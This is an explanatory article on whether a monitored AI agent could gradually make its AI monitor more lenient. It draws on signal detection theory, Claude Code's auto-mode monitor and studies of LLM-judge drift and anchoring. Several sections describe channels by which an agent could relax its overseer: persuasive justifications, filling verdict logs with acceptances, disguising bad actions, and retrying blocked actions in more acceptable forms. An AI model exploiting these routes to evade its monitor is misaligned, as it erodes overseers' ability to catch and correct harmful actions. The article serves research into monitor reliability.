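# Could a monitored model gradually shift the judgments of its AI monitor?

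## AI monitors and what it means for their standards to move

An AI monitor is a language model that reads the output or actions of another model, called the monitored model, and returns a verdict on them. The verdict may be a single word such as "allow" or "block", a number, or a short written report for a human. Companies use AI monitors because language models now work as agents, often for hours, and produce far more text than any team of people could read. These agents run commands, browse the web, write and execute code, and hand tasks to other agents.

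Researchers and companies use large language models (LLMs) to grade essays, rank chatbot answers and label abusive posts. A model doing any of these jobs is called an LLM judge. An AI monitor is an LLM judge used for oversight, and much of what researchers know about how monitors might behave comes from experiments on LLM judges in other jobs.

A monitor that follows an agent through a long task reads a lot of text written by the model it is checking. Over one long session or many sessions, that text might change how strict the monitor is. The monitor could then approve an action it would have blocked earlier, even though no one decided to change its standards.

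Using one AI model to monitor another is already widespread. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests the most capable models before their release, published three documents on monitoring on December 2, 2026. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a technical report, describes it as common now to use a language model as the monitor, alongside conventional security and network monitoring, to block harmful actions before an agent completes them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) calls it typical for one frontier agent to monitor another. *Technical primer* (AISI, 2026) defines a system's monitorability as the degree to which an observer can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what the system is doing and whether it works as intended. Monitoring in this sense looks for mistakes,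 unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody sanctioned, and a detection can trigger an automated safeguard or send the case to a human.

AI companies depend even more on AI monitors internally. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that these monitors, often built from a developer's own internal models, are now the main oversight of the agents developers run in-house. This all happened quickly, and AISI warns that many of the techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

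### What a monitor reads

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists four places where an overseer can look: the model's internal activations (the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output), its chain of thought (the text in which it works through a task before it answers or acts), its actions in the outside world, and the messages that agents send each other. A language model can read all of these except the activations, for which developers train small separate classifiers called probes.

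Developers disagree about how much of the readable material a monitor should get. The argument for including the chain of thought is that it can reveal an intention to misbehave before any harm occurs. *Monitoring Monitorability*, which proposes ways to measure monitorability, found that monitors with access to the reasoning outperform monitors that see only actions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability (2025)*, a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, recommends monitoring the chain of thought but acknowledges that some misbehavior will be missed and that the opportunity to monitor this way may be fragile.

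Anthropic chose differently for Claude Code, its coding agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that receives only the user's messages and the agent's bare commands. Anthropic strips out the agent's explanations, its descriptions of its commands and the commands' results. It removed the results mainly to keep hostile instructions in files and web pages away from the monitor. It removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the monitor to make a bad decision, for instance by writing that the user had implicitly approved a deletion earlier.

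These choices conflict because a chain of thought is evidence about the monitored model, often the best available, but it is also text that the monitored model wrote and that goes straight into the monitor's input.

A language model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time. A monitor's window holds its instructions, the case before it, and anything else the surrounding software adds, which might include earlier parts of the session, the monitor's own past verdicts or a running summary. In ordinary use, a language model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it responds) don't change between requests. So when the software clears the window, nothing from earlier rounds remains unless someone saved it elsewhere or retrained the model on it. A fresh-context judge sees only its instructions and the present case. By contrast, when a monitor accompanies an agent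 through a whole working day, the monitored model may have written most of the text in the monitor's window by evening.

### From a score to a decision

In the simplest arrangement, the monitor gives each action a suspicion score, say from 0 to 100, and the software blocks any action that scores at or above a threshold, say 70. The operator sets the threshold and can look it up at any time.

A judge's standard is how much evidence of wrongdoing, or how little quality, it takes for the judge to reject something. This is different from the threshold applied to its scores. Suppose a monitor with a threshold of 70 scores a file deletion at 75 in March and an identical deletion at 65 in June. The monitor now allows a deletion it would have blocked in March, so its standard has moved even though no setting has changed. Many monitors answer only yes or no, without a score. They have no threshold,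 and their standard lies entirely in how the model responds to the text in its context window.

Claude Code has a monitor of this kind, which Anthropic describes in unusual detail. The monitor doesn't check harmless operations, such as reading files, or edits inside the user's project. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions that could do real damage go to a first stage, which is instructed to err on the side of blocking and answers with a single token (a word or part of a word). If the answer is "block", a second stage reviews the action. It receives the same input, except that the final instruction now asks for careful reasoning before the verdict. If the second stage also blocks the action, the agent receives the refusal with the reason and may try something else. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops and escalates to the human.

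In August 2026 Anthropic announced that this check would replace command-by-command human approval as the default on most of its individual and team plans. OpenAI uses more layers for its internal agents. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a sequence of activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response.

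Anthropic tested its two stages on 10,000 real commands from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary commands and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones. With the second stage added, wrongful blocks fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. The miss rate alone is not enough to tell whether the full system is a worse judge than the first stage or just a more lenient one.

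### A moved standard and lost discrimination

Signal detection theory addresses questions like this. Engineers used it to describe how a receiver picks a signal out of noise, and psychologists then adopted it to study perception and medical diagnosis. The theory separates how well a detector can tell signal from noise from how much evidence it needs before it reports a signal. For example, a sentry challenges more shadows in wartime than in peacetime because the sentry needs less evidence before calling out, even though the sentry's eyesight is the same. As a result, the sentry stops more intruders but also raises more false alarms.

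Suppose every case a monitor reviews produces some amount of apparent evidence of wrongdoing. Harmless cases produce less on average than bad ones, but both vary, forming two overlapping bell curves. The distance between the peaks, in units of the curves' common standard deviation, is d′ ("d-prime"). It measures the monitor's discrimination, or how well it separates bad cases from harmless ones. The monitor rejects every case whose evidence exceeds some cutoff, and c is the position of that cutoff, measured from the midpoint between the peaks. A higher c makes the monitor more lenient, because it needs more evidence to reject a case.

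The bad cases then have their peak at d′/2 and the harmless ones at −d′/2. The share of each curve that lies above c gives the two rates that matter:

catch rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Φ(0), for instance, is one half.

A monitor with d′ = 2 and c = 0.5 catches Φ(0.5), or 69%, of bad cases and wrongly flags Φ(−1.5), or 7%, of harmless ones. It could then go wrong in one of three ways.

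| What changed | d′ | c | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 2 | 0.5 | 69% | 7% |
| The monitor demands more evidence | 2 | 1 | 50% | 2% |
| The monitor separates cases less well | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 16% |
| Bad cases look milder, cutoff stays put | 1.5 | 0.75 | 50% | 7% |

The catch rate drops to 50% in both cases, so an operator needs the false alarm rate to tell them apart. If the monitor has become more lenient, it flags fewer harmful and harmless cases alike, so false alarms fall along with catches. If it has become worse at distinguishing harmful cases from harmless ones, false alarms rise as catches fall.

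The last row shows a complication that matters particularly for AI monitors. A monitored model might learn to make bad conduct look more innocent while the monitor keeps applying the same cutoff to the same evidence. Harmless cases don't change, so the false alarm rate stays at 7%. But c still rises, because it is measured from the midpoint, which has shifted. A rise in c alone doesn't prove that the monitor has relaxed its standard.

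The formulas can also be used in reverse to calculate d′ and c from the two observed rates. They give a d′ of about 2.9 and a c of about −0.07 for Anthropic's first stage, and about 3.6 and 0.85 for the full two-stage system. On this reading, the second stage made the monitor considerably more lenient and also somewhat better at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones, even though it caught fewer dangerous ones. These estimates are rough because they assume two bell curves of equal width and the miss rates are based on 52 cases. The 95% interval for the full system's 17% miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. Even at 30%, the full system's d′ would be about 3.2, still above 2.9, though the first stage's estimate is no more certain.

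To compare its monitor with human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the testers refused the command 13.6% of the time and that the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while the monitor's rate stayed flat.

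The humans' decline may well reflect a slipping standard, since people who click "approve" all day presumably begin to approve everything. But they may also have stopped reading the prompts closely enough to tell a dangerous one from a routine one. Anthropic gives no refusal rates for harmless prompts by session length, so readers can't use its figures to separate the two explanations. The monitor's flat line is encouraging, but it comes from the company that sells the product, and the dangerous commands came from the experimenters, not from an agent whose earlier output might have influenced the monitor.

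Most current concerns about monitoring involve d′, a measure of how well a monitor can tell bad behavior from acceptable behavior. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how well models reason without writing their thoughts down, and how far they can control what they do write. Both abilities make the chain of thought weaker evidence, and the company concludes that models will become harder to monitor through it as they grow more intelligent. Taylor and colleagues likewise find that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had anticipated. These changes leave the monitor with less evidence, but a monitor could also grow lenient when it has plenty of evidence.

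### Drift and steering

Drift is a change over time in the verdict a judge would give on the same case, whatever the cause. The same case seldom comes up twice in ordinary work, so a change in a monitor's verdicts may reflect a change in the cases. If a monitor blocks fewer actions in June than in March, for example, the agent may be behaving better. Detecting drift requires holding the case fixed, for instance by having the monitor repeatedly judge the same labelled cases (reference items).

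Steering is drift that favors the monitored model and is caused by its output. It doesn't have to be intentional. An agent that writes long, courteous justifications because its training rewarded them would be steering its monitor if those justifications made the monitor more lenient later. Plenty of drift isn't steering. If a vendor replaces the monitor's underlying model with a newer version that is less suspicious of shell scripts, the monitored model benefits, but its output didn't cause the change.

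A single wrong verdict doesn't show that a monitor's standards have moved. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined follow one pattern. The monitor recognises that a command is dangerous, finds something in the session that looks like the user's consent, and doesn't check whether that consent covers the command. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. This is a serious weakness, but a monitor that makes the same mistake on the same transcript a month later hasn't drifted.

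Deliberately revising a monitor's rules also changes its verdicts on the same case, but it differs from drift, which nobody decides on and no change log records. Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attack its monitor with synthetic misbehavior, and then strengthened the monitor, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. Anthropic reports that the monitor's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%, so it now blocks actions that it used to allow. But someone decided on this change, tested it against attacks held back for the purpose, and could undo it.

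A harder borderline case is a monitor that has watched an agent behave well for a month. It arguably has a reason to interpret an ambiguous action more charitably, so its leniency might be earned trust rather than an error.

### The argument in five premises

The claim that a monitored model could gradually shift its monitor's judgments needs five things to be true.

1. Something persists between judgments. It could be text in the context window, saved notes or summaries, or weights that someone has retrained on earlier cases.
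2. The monitored model's output reaches whatever persists.
3. That material changes the monitor's verdicts on unchanged conduct.
4. The changes add up over time. They don't fade, cancel out or stop at some small fixed size.
5. Something selects output that produces leniency.

An engineer can settle the first two premises for a given system by reading its code. The first is false for a judge that has fixed weights and starts each case with a fresh context, so the argument does not apply to it. Persuasive text in a case may still affect such a judge, but the effect ends with that case. For a monitor that keeps notes, the first premise might be true and the second false, if the notes hold only the user's instructions.

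The third premise is a claim about how language models respond to text, and only experiments can settle it. The phrase "unchanged conduct" means that the monitor's verdict must change in a way that no change in the facts explains. If an agent truthfully explains that the folder it wants to delete is a temporary copy, the monitor should become more lenient about that deletion, so this change doesn't count.

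Some invented numbers illustrate the fourth. Suppose the monitor from the table starts with d′ = 2 and c = 0.5, and every round of reading raises c by 0.01. After one round, the catch rate falls by about a third of a percentage point, too little for a spot check to detect. After fifty rounds, c reaches 1 and the monitor catches 50% of bad cases, down from 69%. If each round instead adds half as much as the one before, c never rises above 0.52 and the catch rate settles a little above 68%, a drop too small to matter. An experiment that measures only the first round can't distinguish between the two cases.

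The fifth premise explains why a monitor's standards would move in one direction. Text that shifts a monitor's judgments might as easily make it stricter as more lenient, and an agent that produced a random mixture of the two would have little net effect. Steering could occur without selection if ordinary agent prose happened to make monitors more lenient, but selection would give us reason to expect steering, and to expect more of it as the selection pressure increases.

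Selection could happen in several places. A developer might train the monitored model against the monitor's verdicts, which would make approved behavior more frequent. A company might keep the agents that its monitor interrupts least. Selection could also happen within a single session, when an agent learns that the monitor has refused an action and why, then tries again. Claude Code works this way, and its agent is instructed to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. This loop favors whatever gets through on the next attempt, which may be safer conduct or the same conduct in a form the monitor accepts more easily.

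## What carries over from one judgment to the next

The first premise is the easiest to attack. If an operator calls the monitor afresh for every action, with the same weights and instructions, the monitor that judges the agent's five-hundredth action is identical to the one that judged its first. The agent can't have gradually shifted the monitor's judgments, because the monitor retains nothing from the previous 499 actions.

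This objection is right for a judge that starts each judgment with a fresh context, and such a judge can't be shifted gradually. But a new call doesn't guarantee a fresh context. Chatbots seem to remember a conversation because the software resends all of it with each new message, and a monitor can work the same way. For example, when Claude Code's monitor judges the agent's second command, its input already includes text the agent wrote earlier, even though Anthropic strips out the agent's explanations.

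Some judges carry over much more. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviews judges that gather evidence over many steps and store what they find. Their storage ranges from a simple buffer of recent steps to a curated library of past failures. Most of these systems keep only a short buffer within a single run, and few reuse experience from one case in the next. This supports the objection when cases are short and separate, but much less when a single case covers an agent's whole working day.

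A monitored model's influence could persist in the monitor's running context, its notes or summaries, a store of its past verdicts, its weights if someone retrains it, or a threshold that people adjust.

### Grading with the history left in

If a monitor keeps the session in its running context, that context includes the agent's output, so premises 1 and 2 are both true almost by construction. Two studies of automated grading, where students are in the monitored model's position, show what can happen next.

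Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, had language models grade reading reports from a graduate course in software engineering. To test the effect of history, they had one model, Grok 4.1 Fast, grade the first 50 reports under three conditions. In the independent condition, the model saw one report at a time, along with the assignment's requirements and a summary of the research papers. In the other two, the prompt also contained every earlier exchange, and the model graded the reports either in alphabetical order of file name or in reverse. The researchers ran each condition three times and averaged the grades.

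Grades given with the history present differed significantly from independent grades, whichever order the reports came in (p < 0.001 for both). Grades from the two orders didn't differ significantly (p = 0.151). The students' rankings also changed. On a scale where 1 means perfectly consistent rankings, agreement between independent grading and alphabetical grading with history was 0.37, compared with at least 0.67 between repeated runs of the same model without history.

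Independent grading was also better at finding weak work. It put 42% of the reports that human teaching assistants had marked low into its own bottom fifth, compared with 33% and 25% for the two conditions with history. But these percentages match 5, 4 and 3 out of 12, so the differences are probably only one or two reports.

This carryover falls well short of steering. The tests show that the grades changed, but not that they rose. Each report also came from a different student, so no student stood to gain from their own report's effect on later grades. The history also made the prompt much longer, which can affect judgments whatever the text contains. Some monitors overlook more in long transcripts, while *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) found that others reject more of everything.

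### An examiner that grades as it goes

The second study more closely resembles a monitor that follows one agent for a long time. Challen and Zilles (2026), in *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, replaced the oral exam with a typed conversation. One model interviewed the student while a second model, the evaluator, stayed hidden. After every message from the student, the evaluator compared the conversation with the rubric, updated a running record of which criteria the student had met, and told the interviewer what to pursue next. It based its final grade on that record. Students received full credit only for knowledge they volunteered. If the interviewer had to draw a point out with specific questions, the student had only partly met the criterion.

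The live evaluator gave the top grade to 20 of 40 attempts. A model from another company, which saw only the rubric and the finished transcript, gave it to 2 of the same 40.

That gap might have meant only that the second model was stricter, so Challen and Zilles regraded the finished transcripts with GPT-5.2, the model that had run the live exams. The two models' grades for the transcripts agreed exactly on 65% of attempts and were within one grade of each other on 39 of 40. Each set agreed exactly with the live grades only about a third of the time. The GPT-5.2 regrading used the same model, rubric and conversations as the live exam. The remaining difference was that GPT-5.2 graded turn by turn from an accumulated record during the exam, but graded the whole transcript at once afterward.

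Challen and Zilles then built a simulated student to reproduce the problem. The student knew all the material but revealed only one fact per question. Under the rubric, such a student can get the second-highest grade at most, but the live system gave it the highest. While probing for more, the evaluator had included terms from the model answer in its instructions to the interviewer, which gave the student help that the evaluator is supposed to discount under the rubric. When the system regraded the whole transcript afterwards, the student got the third-highest of the four grades.

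So at least some of the leniency came from the evaluator's own earlier turns, and the student contributed only by being terse. This still fits the definition of steering, which doesn't require intent. The live evaluator was managing a conversation and grading it at the same time, so it may have lost track of who had said what first rather than relaxed its standard.

The study covers only 11 students, in a course where these grades didn't count, and it doesn't establish which grades were right. When the two authors graded ten of the transcripts without seeing the machine's grades, they agreed exactly on six. The live grades were at the lenient end of the range, but human graders spanned that range too.

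Deliberate manipulation failed in the tests Challen and Zilles ran before letting students use the system. A simulated "social engineer", who knew nothing about the topic, used psychological pressure to try to extract answers or influence the grade. It received the lowest grade, as did five other simulated cheats. These results offer limited reassurance, because the developers revised the system until it passed the tests. The grader also had little reason to be lenient with a student who knew nothing. Manipulation by a student with a partial answer would be more worrying, since the live evaluator was too generous with students who showed some knowledge.

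*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, a 2026 study of safety judges, found that most of them kept the same verdict on a large majority of samples after receiving additional context. The verdicts that did change tended to be on samples with rarer wording, for which the judge presumably had less relevant training data. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found that giving an answer makes a model more confident in it and less willing to change it. (Researchers can test this by asking a model the same question with no memory of its first answer, which they can't do with people.) A monitor that can see its own earlier verdicts might therefore stick with an early "block" or an early "allow".

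### Notes and summaries

Long sessions can outgrow a context window, so designers have to decide what to keep. A paper by You and colleagues describes judges that summarise older steps once the history grows too long, and others that rewrite a compact record after each turn. A summary drops most of the agent's words, but it restates the remaining content in the monitor's words and may omit its source. If an agent writes that the user approved deleting temporary folders, the monitor might record "user approved deletions" without noting that the claim came from the agent.

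Some judges rewrite their own instructions. *Becoming Experienced Judges* (Jwa, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) describes one that compares pairs of answers to questions about images. It uses a standing set of guidelines to write evaluation criteria for each new case. After each verdict it writes feedback on its performance, and after every four cases it uses that feedback to update the guidelines. Since the judge writes the feedback after reading the answers, the models that wrote those answers can indirectly influence its instructions.

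In this experiment the accumulated guidelines mostly helped. Accuracy rose from 63% with a fixed prompt to 75% on one benchmark, but fell from 81% to 80% on another. A version that needed fewer resources learned only from cases where the judge's verdict changed when the two answers swapped places. It improved on both benchmarks, to 68% and 84%. Shuffling the cases into three different orders made little difference. Persistence is evidently not harmful in itself, and a monitor may improve by learning the quirks of the system it protects.

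But the experiment couldn't have detected a slipping standard. A judge that must pick the better of two answers never has to decide whether either is good enough, so it has no threshold that could slip. It also learned without access to correct labels, and Jwa and colleagues acknowledge that it can't identify cases where it is consistently wrong. A monitor that had become uniformly lenient would be consistently wrong, and its own feedback wouldn't reveal the error.

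According to You and colleagues, tests of an early agentic judge with and without its memory modules suggested that memory helped little and might let errors spread from one step to the next.

### Stored verdicts

A monitor might also keep a log of past cases and its verdicts, and consult a few of them as examples. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested how the mix of verdicts in such examples affects a judge. Their judge, the small model Llama 3.1 8B, decided whether answers to questions about videos were acceptable. They kept the answers the same and changed only the four worked examples in the judge's prompt, varying the balance of "yes" and "no" verdicts.

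The judge accepted answers about as often as human annotators did when its examples were balanced or had three rejections and one acceptance. When the examples had three acceptances and one rejection, it accepted 86% of answers on one benchmark, where the annotators accepted 56.5%, and 83% on a second, where they accepted 63.5%.

Ahmad and colleagues published the judge's errors, so it is possible to calculate discrimination and standard separately, taking the human consensus as the truth. These are the results for the first benchmark:

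| Verdicts in the four examples | Bad answers rejected | Good answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 accept, 3 reject | 62% | 27% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 accept, 2 reject (first set) | 54% | 37% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 accept, 2 reject (second set) | 62% | 32% | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 3 accept, 1 reject | 24% | 6% | 0.8 | 1.1 |

Almost all of this change was in the judge's standard for rejecting an answer. With mostly accepting examples, the judge told good answers from bad about as well as it did with the other sets, which was not very well, but it needed far more evidence before it rejected anything. The result was similar on the second benchmark, where c rose from between 0.2 and 0.3 to 0.9.

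For monitoring, the asymmetry of the effect matters as much as its size. An equal tilt towards rejection didn't make the judge stricter. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned towards acceptance, so a tilt towards rejection had to overcome that lean first, while a tilt towards acceptance added to it. If monitors behave this way, pushes in opposite directions won't cancel out. A monitor's log will also rarely be balanced, because most of what a coding agent does is harmless and most verdicts on it, perhaps ninety-nine in a hundred, will be "allow". An agent could therefore fill the log with acceptances by behaving well for a while, without writing anything persuasive.

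The evidence for this is thin, however. Each benchmark had only one set of examples tilted towards acceptance, and that set also had a different mix of question types. The experimenters chose the examples, whereas a real log would hold the judge's own earlier decisions. Earlier examples might also influence a larger model less. Logs may store numbers instead of verdicts. The next section covers *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, a 2026 experiment that kept scores between rounds of revision, along with other evidence on anchoring.

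### Retraining and adjusted thresholds

Two further channels survive even if the software wipes the monitor's context after every case.

If a developer retrains a monitor on its own past verdicts, the monitored model's output becomes training data labeled by the monitor. Each dangerous action that the monitor wrongly allowed is then used as an example of harmless behavior. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of evaluation and safety research, that stacking one model-based evaluation on another adds uncertainty unless human judgments or real task outcomes anchor it.

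Self-training can still improve a judge, though. *J-Zero*, a 2026 system that trains a judge alongside the model it judges, uses preference labels from inside its own loop. When its developers checked two kinds of these labels against an outside model, that model agreed with one kind more than 60% of the time in every round of training, but with the other only 21% of the time in the first round and less than half the time until the fourth. The judge still improved on an independent benchmark. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, describes another method, in which a model judges its own judgments and the gains slowed in later rounds. A safer design relies on an outside source of truth. *VERA*, a 2026 method for updating a judge after deployment, trains the judge only towards verified reference verdicts and uses the judge's own reliability only to weight them.

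Earlier judgments can also affect later ones through operators, who revise monitors that raise too many false alarms. AISI, for example, revised its monitor for cheating in evaluations several times to reduce false alarms. Han and colleagues note that excessive blocking builds pressure to override a monitor or turn it off. This pressure favors leniency, because people notice false alarms within minutes but may never discover a missed action.

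Suppose that the operator of the monitor in the earlier signal-detection table raises c by 0.1 after each wave of complaints. After five waves, the monitor has moved from the table's first row to its second. It raises fewer false alarms but now catches only half of the bad cases. Each change is deliberate and will appear in a log, but nobody decided on the total increase of 0.5. An agent whose harmless work often looks suspicious would cause this shift faster than one whose work looks ordinary, because its output sets off more false alarms.

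AISI guarded against this by also testing its monitor on cheating examples that staff had identified by hand, which gave it an estimate of what the monitor missed. Without a set of known cases, an operator who tunes a monitor sees only one of the two error rates.

### What a fresh context closes off

The stateless-monitor objection can now be more precise.

| Where influence persists | How the monitored model's output gets there | Does a fresh context close it? |
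|---|---|---|
| Running context | Directly | Yes |
| Notes or summaries | The monitor restates it | Yes, if the software withholds the notes too |
| Stored verdicts | Through the mix of past decisions | Yes, if the software withholds them or uses a fixed set |
| Retrained weights | As training cases | No |
| Adjusted threshold | Through the alarms it sets off | No |

Closing the first three also limits what the monitor can detect. A judge that sees one action at a time can't recognise a plan spread over twenty harmless-looking steps, and You et al. describe judges that keep a history because they can't score the current step without it. The operator decides how large a case is, so they can get around this by submitting the whole session as a single case. The monitor still starts fresh, with no notes or verdicts from earlier cases, but its input again includes the agent's text from the whole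 day.

A monitor that never changes can still start making different mistakes. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, a 2026 study of judges that score successive versions of an agent, points out that each release changes the outputs the judge assesses. If a new agent's bad actions look milder than the old one's, a frozen monitor will miss more of them, as in the last row of the signal-detection table. That is a danger for oversight, but the monitor would still judge any given case the same way as before.

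### How small shifts could add up

The earlier example for premise 4 contrasted a shift that keeps growing with one that levels off almost at once. Which of these happens depends on how much of the earlier leniency is still there when the next round adds its own. A very simple model, offered purely as an illustration, makes this explicit:

s(t+1) = a·s(t) + b

Here s(t) is how far the monitor's standard has moved towards leniency after t rounds, in the same units as c. The number b is the push each round adds, and a is the share of the existing shift that lasts into the next round. If a lies between −1 and 1, the shift settles at b/(1 − a), where each round's push replaces what fades.

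The table uses b = 0.02 and the same monitor as before, which starts out catching 69% of bad cases.

| a | Shift after 1 round | After 10 | After 50 | Eventually | Catch rate after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.37 | levels off at 0.40 | 55% |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 1.00 | grows without limit | 31% |
| −0.3 | 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.015 | settles near 0.015 | 69% |

With a = 0.95, the monitor loses 5% of its accumulated leniency each round, so the leniency eventually stops growing, but only after it has done real damage. With a = 1, the monitor loses none of it. With a negative a, the monitor overcorrects, as a person might if they suspected they had been too lenient, and the shift stays small.

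Premise 4 requires a to be close enough to 1 that the eventual shift, b/(1 − a), is large. The size of the push, b, matters too, but with a = −0.3, even a push ten times larger would produce a shift of only 0.15. An experiment would also have to run for more than ten rounds to distinguish a = 0.95 from a = 1. After ten rounds, the shifts they produce differ by only 0.04, which no realistic test of a monitor would detect.

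The likely value of a differs between the five channels. A threshold stays where someone puts it, so there a is 1 until somebody moves it back. Retrained weights also last until the next retraining. A running context that drops its oldest text forgets at whatever rate the text scrolls out. Notes are harder to guess, because a monitor that rewrites its summary each round starts from the previous summary and may preserve an early error indefinitely. (A reset returns s to zero, which changes the picture considerably.)

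Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, fitted a very similar equation to real conversations. They measured how far a model's word-by-word predictions departed from those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, as a conversation went on. In one task, a model had to keep rewriting a passage under fixed rules while the user made increasingly awkward requests to break them. The departures levelled off. In the notation above, their fits to conversations without corrective reminders give *a* as about 0.04, −0.05 and −0.43 for three models, all far from 1.

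That is evidence against runaway drift, but it doesn't transfer easily to monitors. The models in these experiments were rewriting text or playing customers, not judging anyone, and the rewriting task lasted only eight turns. Noisy measurements can also hide a slow trend, because this kind of fit would return a value of *a* near zero if each turn's measurement were pure noise around a constant level. One of the fits with reminders gives *a* = −1.44, which in this model would mean swings that grow larger every turn, although Dongre and colleagues report a stable level for it. Eight turns are too few to estimate *a* precisely. They also provide little evidence about notes, thresholds and retrained weights, where *a* is most likely to be close to 1.

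## The pull of earlier scores and verdicts

An earlier score or verdict that stays in a monitor's context can shift the next one toward it (anchoring) or away from it (contrast). In the classic demonstration of anchoring, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them what percentage of UN countries were African. People who had seen the wheel stop at 10 guessed 25%, and people who had seen it stop at 65 guessed 45%. An example of contrast is that a lukewarm bath feels cold after a hot one.

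Whether a monitor's scores shift toward its earlier ones (anchoring) or away from them (contrast) affects whether small pushes build up. Suppose an agent keeps proposing the same risky action, which deserves a suspicion score of 75, and the monitor blocks anything that scores 70 or more. The agent's explanation lowers the score by 4 points each time. A monitor with no memory scores the action 71 every time and always blocks it. After the first attempt, a monitor prone to anchoring starts a quarter of the way from 75 toward its last score, before the explanation takes off 4 points. Its scores are 71, 70 and 69.75, so it allows the third attempt. A monitor prone to contrast shifts its starting point by the same fraction in the opposite direction. Its scores are 71, 72 and 71.75, then settle near 71.8, so it always blocks the action.

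The level where the scores settle depends heavily on the strength of the anchoring. In this example they level off at about 69.7, but if the monitor moved each score nine tenths of the way toward the previous one, they would level off at 35. Anchoring amplifies only a repeated push. If the explanation had no effect, one mistaken score of 60 would be followed by a 71 and then a 74, and the mistake would fade away. In the accumulation model above, anchoring makes *a* positive and contrast makes it negative.

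### Scores left over from an earlier round

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Ante Kapetanovic and colleagues at the messaging company Infobip tested how an earlier score affects an LLM judge. They used a loop in which the judge scores a piece of work from 0 to 5, accepts it at 4 or above, and otherwise sends it back for revision. They wrote 20 tasks, five each in summarization, code review, creative writing and factual questions, and had GPT-5.2 produce one competent but unexceptional answer to each, which stayed the same throughout the experiment.

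Eight other models judged the texts under three prompts. The first contained only the task, the answer and the scoring rubric. The second added that the answer was a revision. The third also gave an attempt number and a prior score. The researchers drew this score at random from between 0 and 3.99, so it carried no information about the text. They ran each combination of model, text and prompt 100 times at each of four randomness settings. Of the resulting 192,000 calls, 185,271 returned a usable score.

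The table compares the prompt that included a prior score with the plain one.

| Judge | Change in score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −8.9 |
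| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges lowered their scores, though two barely did. (The rises in acceptance for the last two Llama models are within the margin of error.) Larger models did not reliably shift less. Among the three Llama models, the smallest shifted most and the middle one didn't shift at all, and two of the most capable judges had the largest shifts in points. Texts that score close to 5 can fall further than they can rise, and this alone might have produced a drop. So Kapetanovic and colleagues also looked at the 60 combinations of model and text where the plain score was between 3 and 4.5. The score fell in 50 of them, and the average change across all 60 was −0.23.

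Code review was the exception, with an average shift of only −0.05, compared with −0.28 to −0.34 for the other three kinds of task. In a joint analysis, the code review effect wasn't clearly different from zero. This is mildly good news for monitors of coding agents, although the result is based on five texts.

The experiment shows that an earlier score influenced these judges, but it may have been reasonable for them to take it into account. The prompt presented the random number as a genuine prior evaluation, and a sensible human reviewer who learned that a colleague had given a paper 1.5 might well look harder for faults.

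### Labels on real messages

The same team ran a second test on data from a system that checks marketing messages for compliance. Human reviewers had labeled each of 441 messages as compliant, drifting or prohibited, and an older classifier had labeled about half of them correctly. GPT-4.1 then judged the messages again, with or without a prior label in the prompt.

The researchers showed GPT-4.1 the old classifier's label for the 222 messages that the classifier had got wrong. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it judged without the label and 11.3% when it could see it. Telling it only that the item was a revision made almost no difference (23.0%). For the 219 messages that the classifier had got right, the researchers supplied one of the two wrong labels at random. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% without a label to 68.5% with one. It switched to the wrong label it was shown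 on 17 of the 167 messages it had judged correctly without a label.

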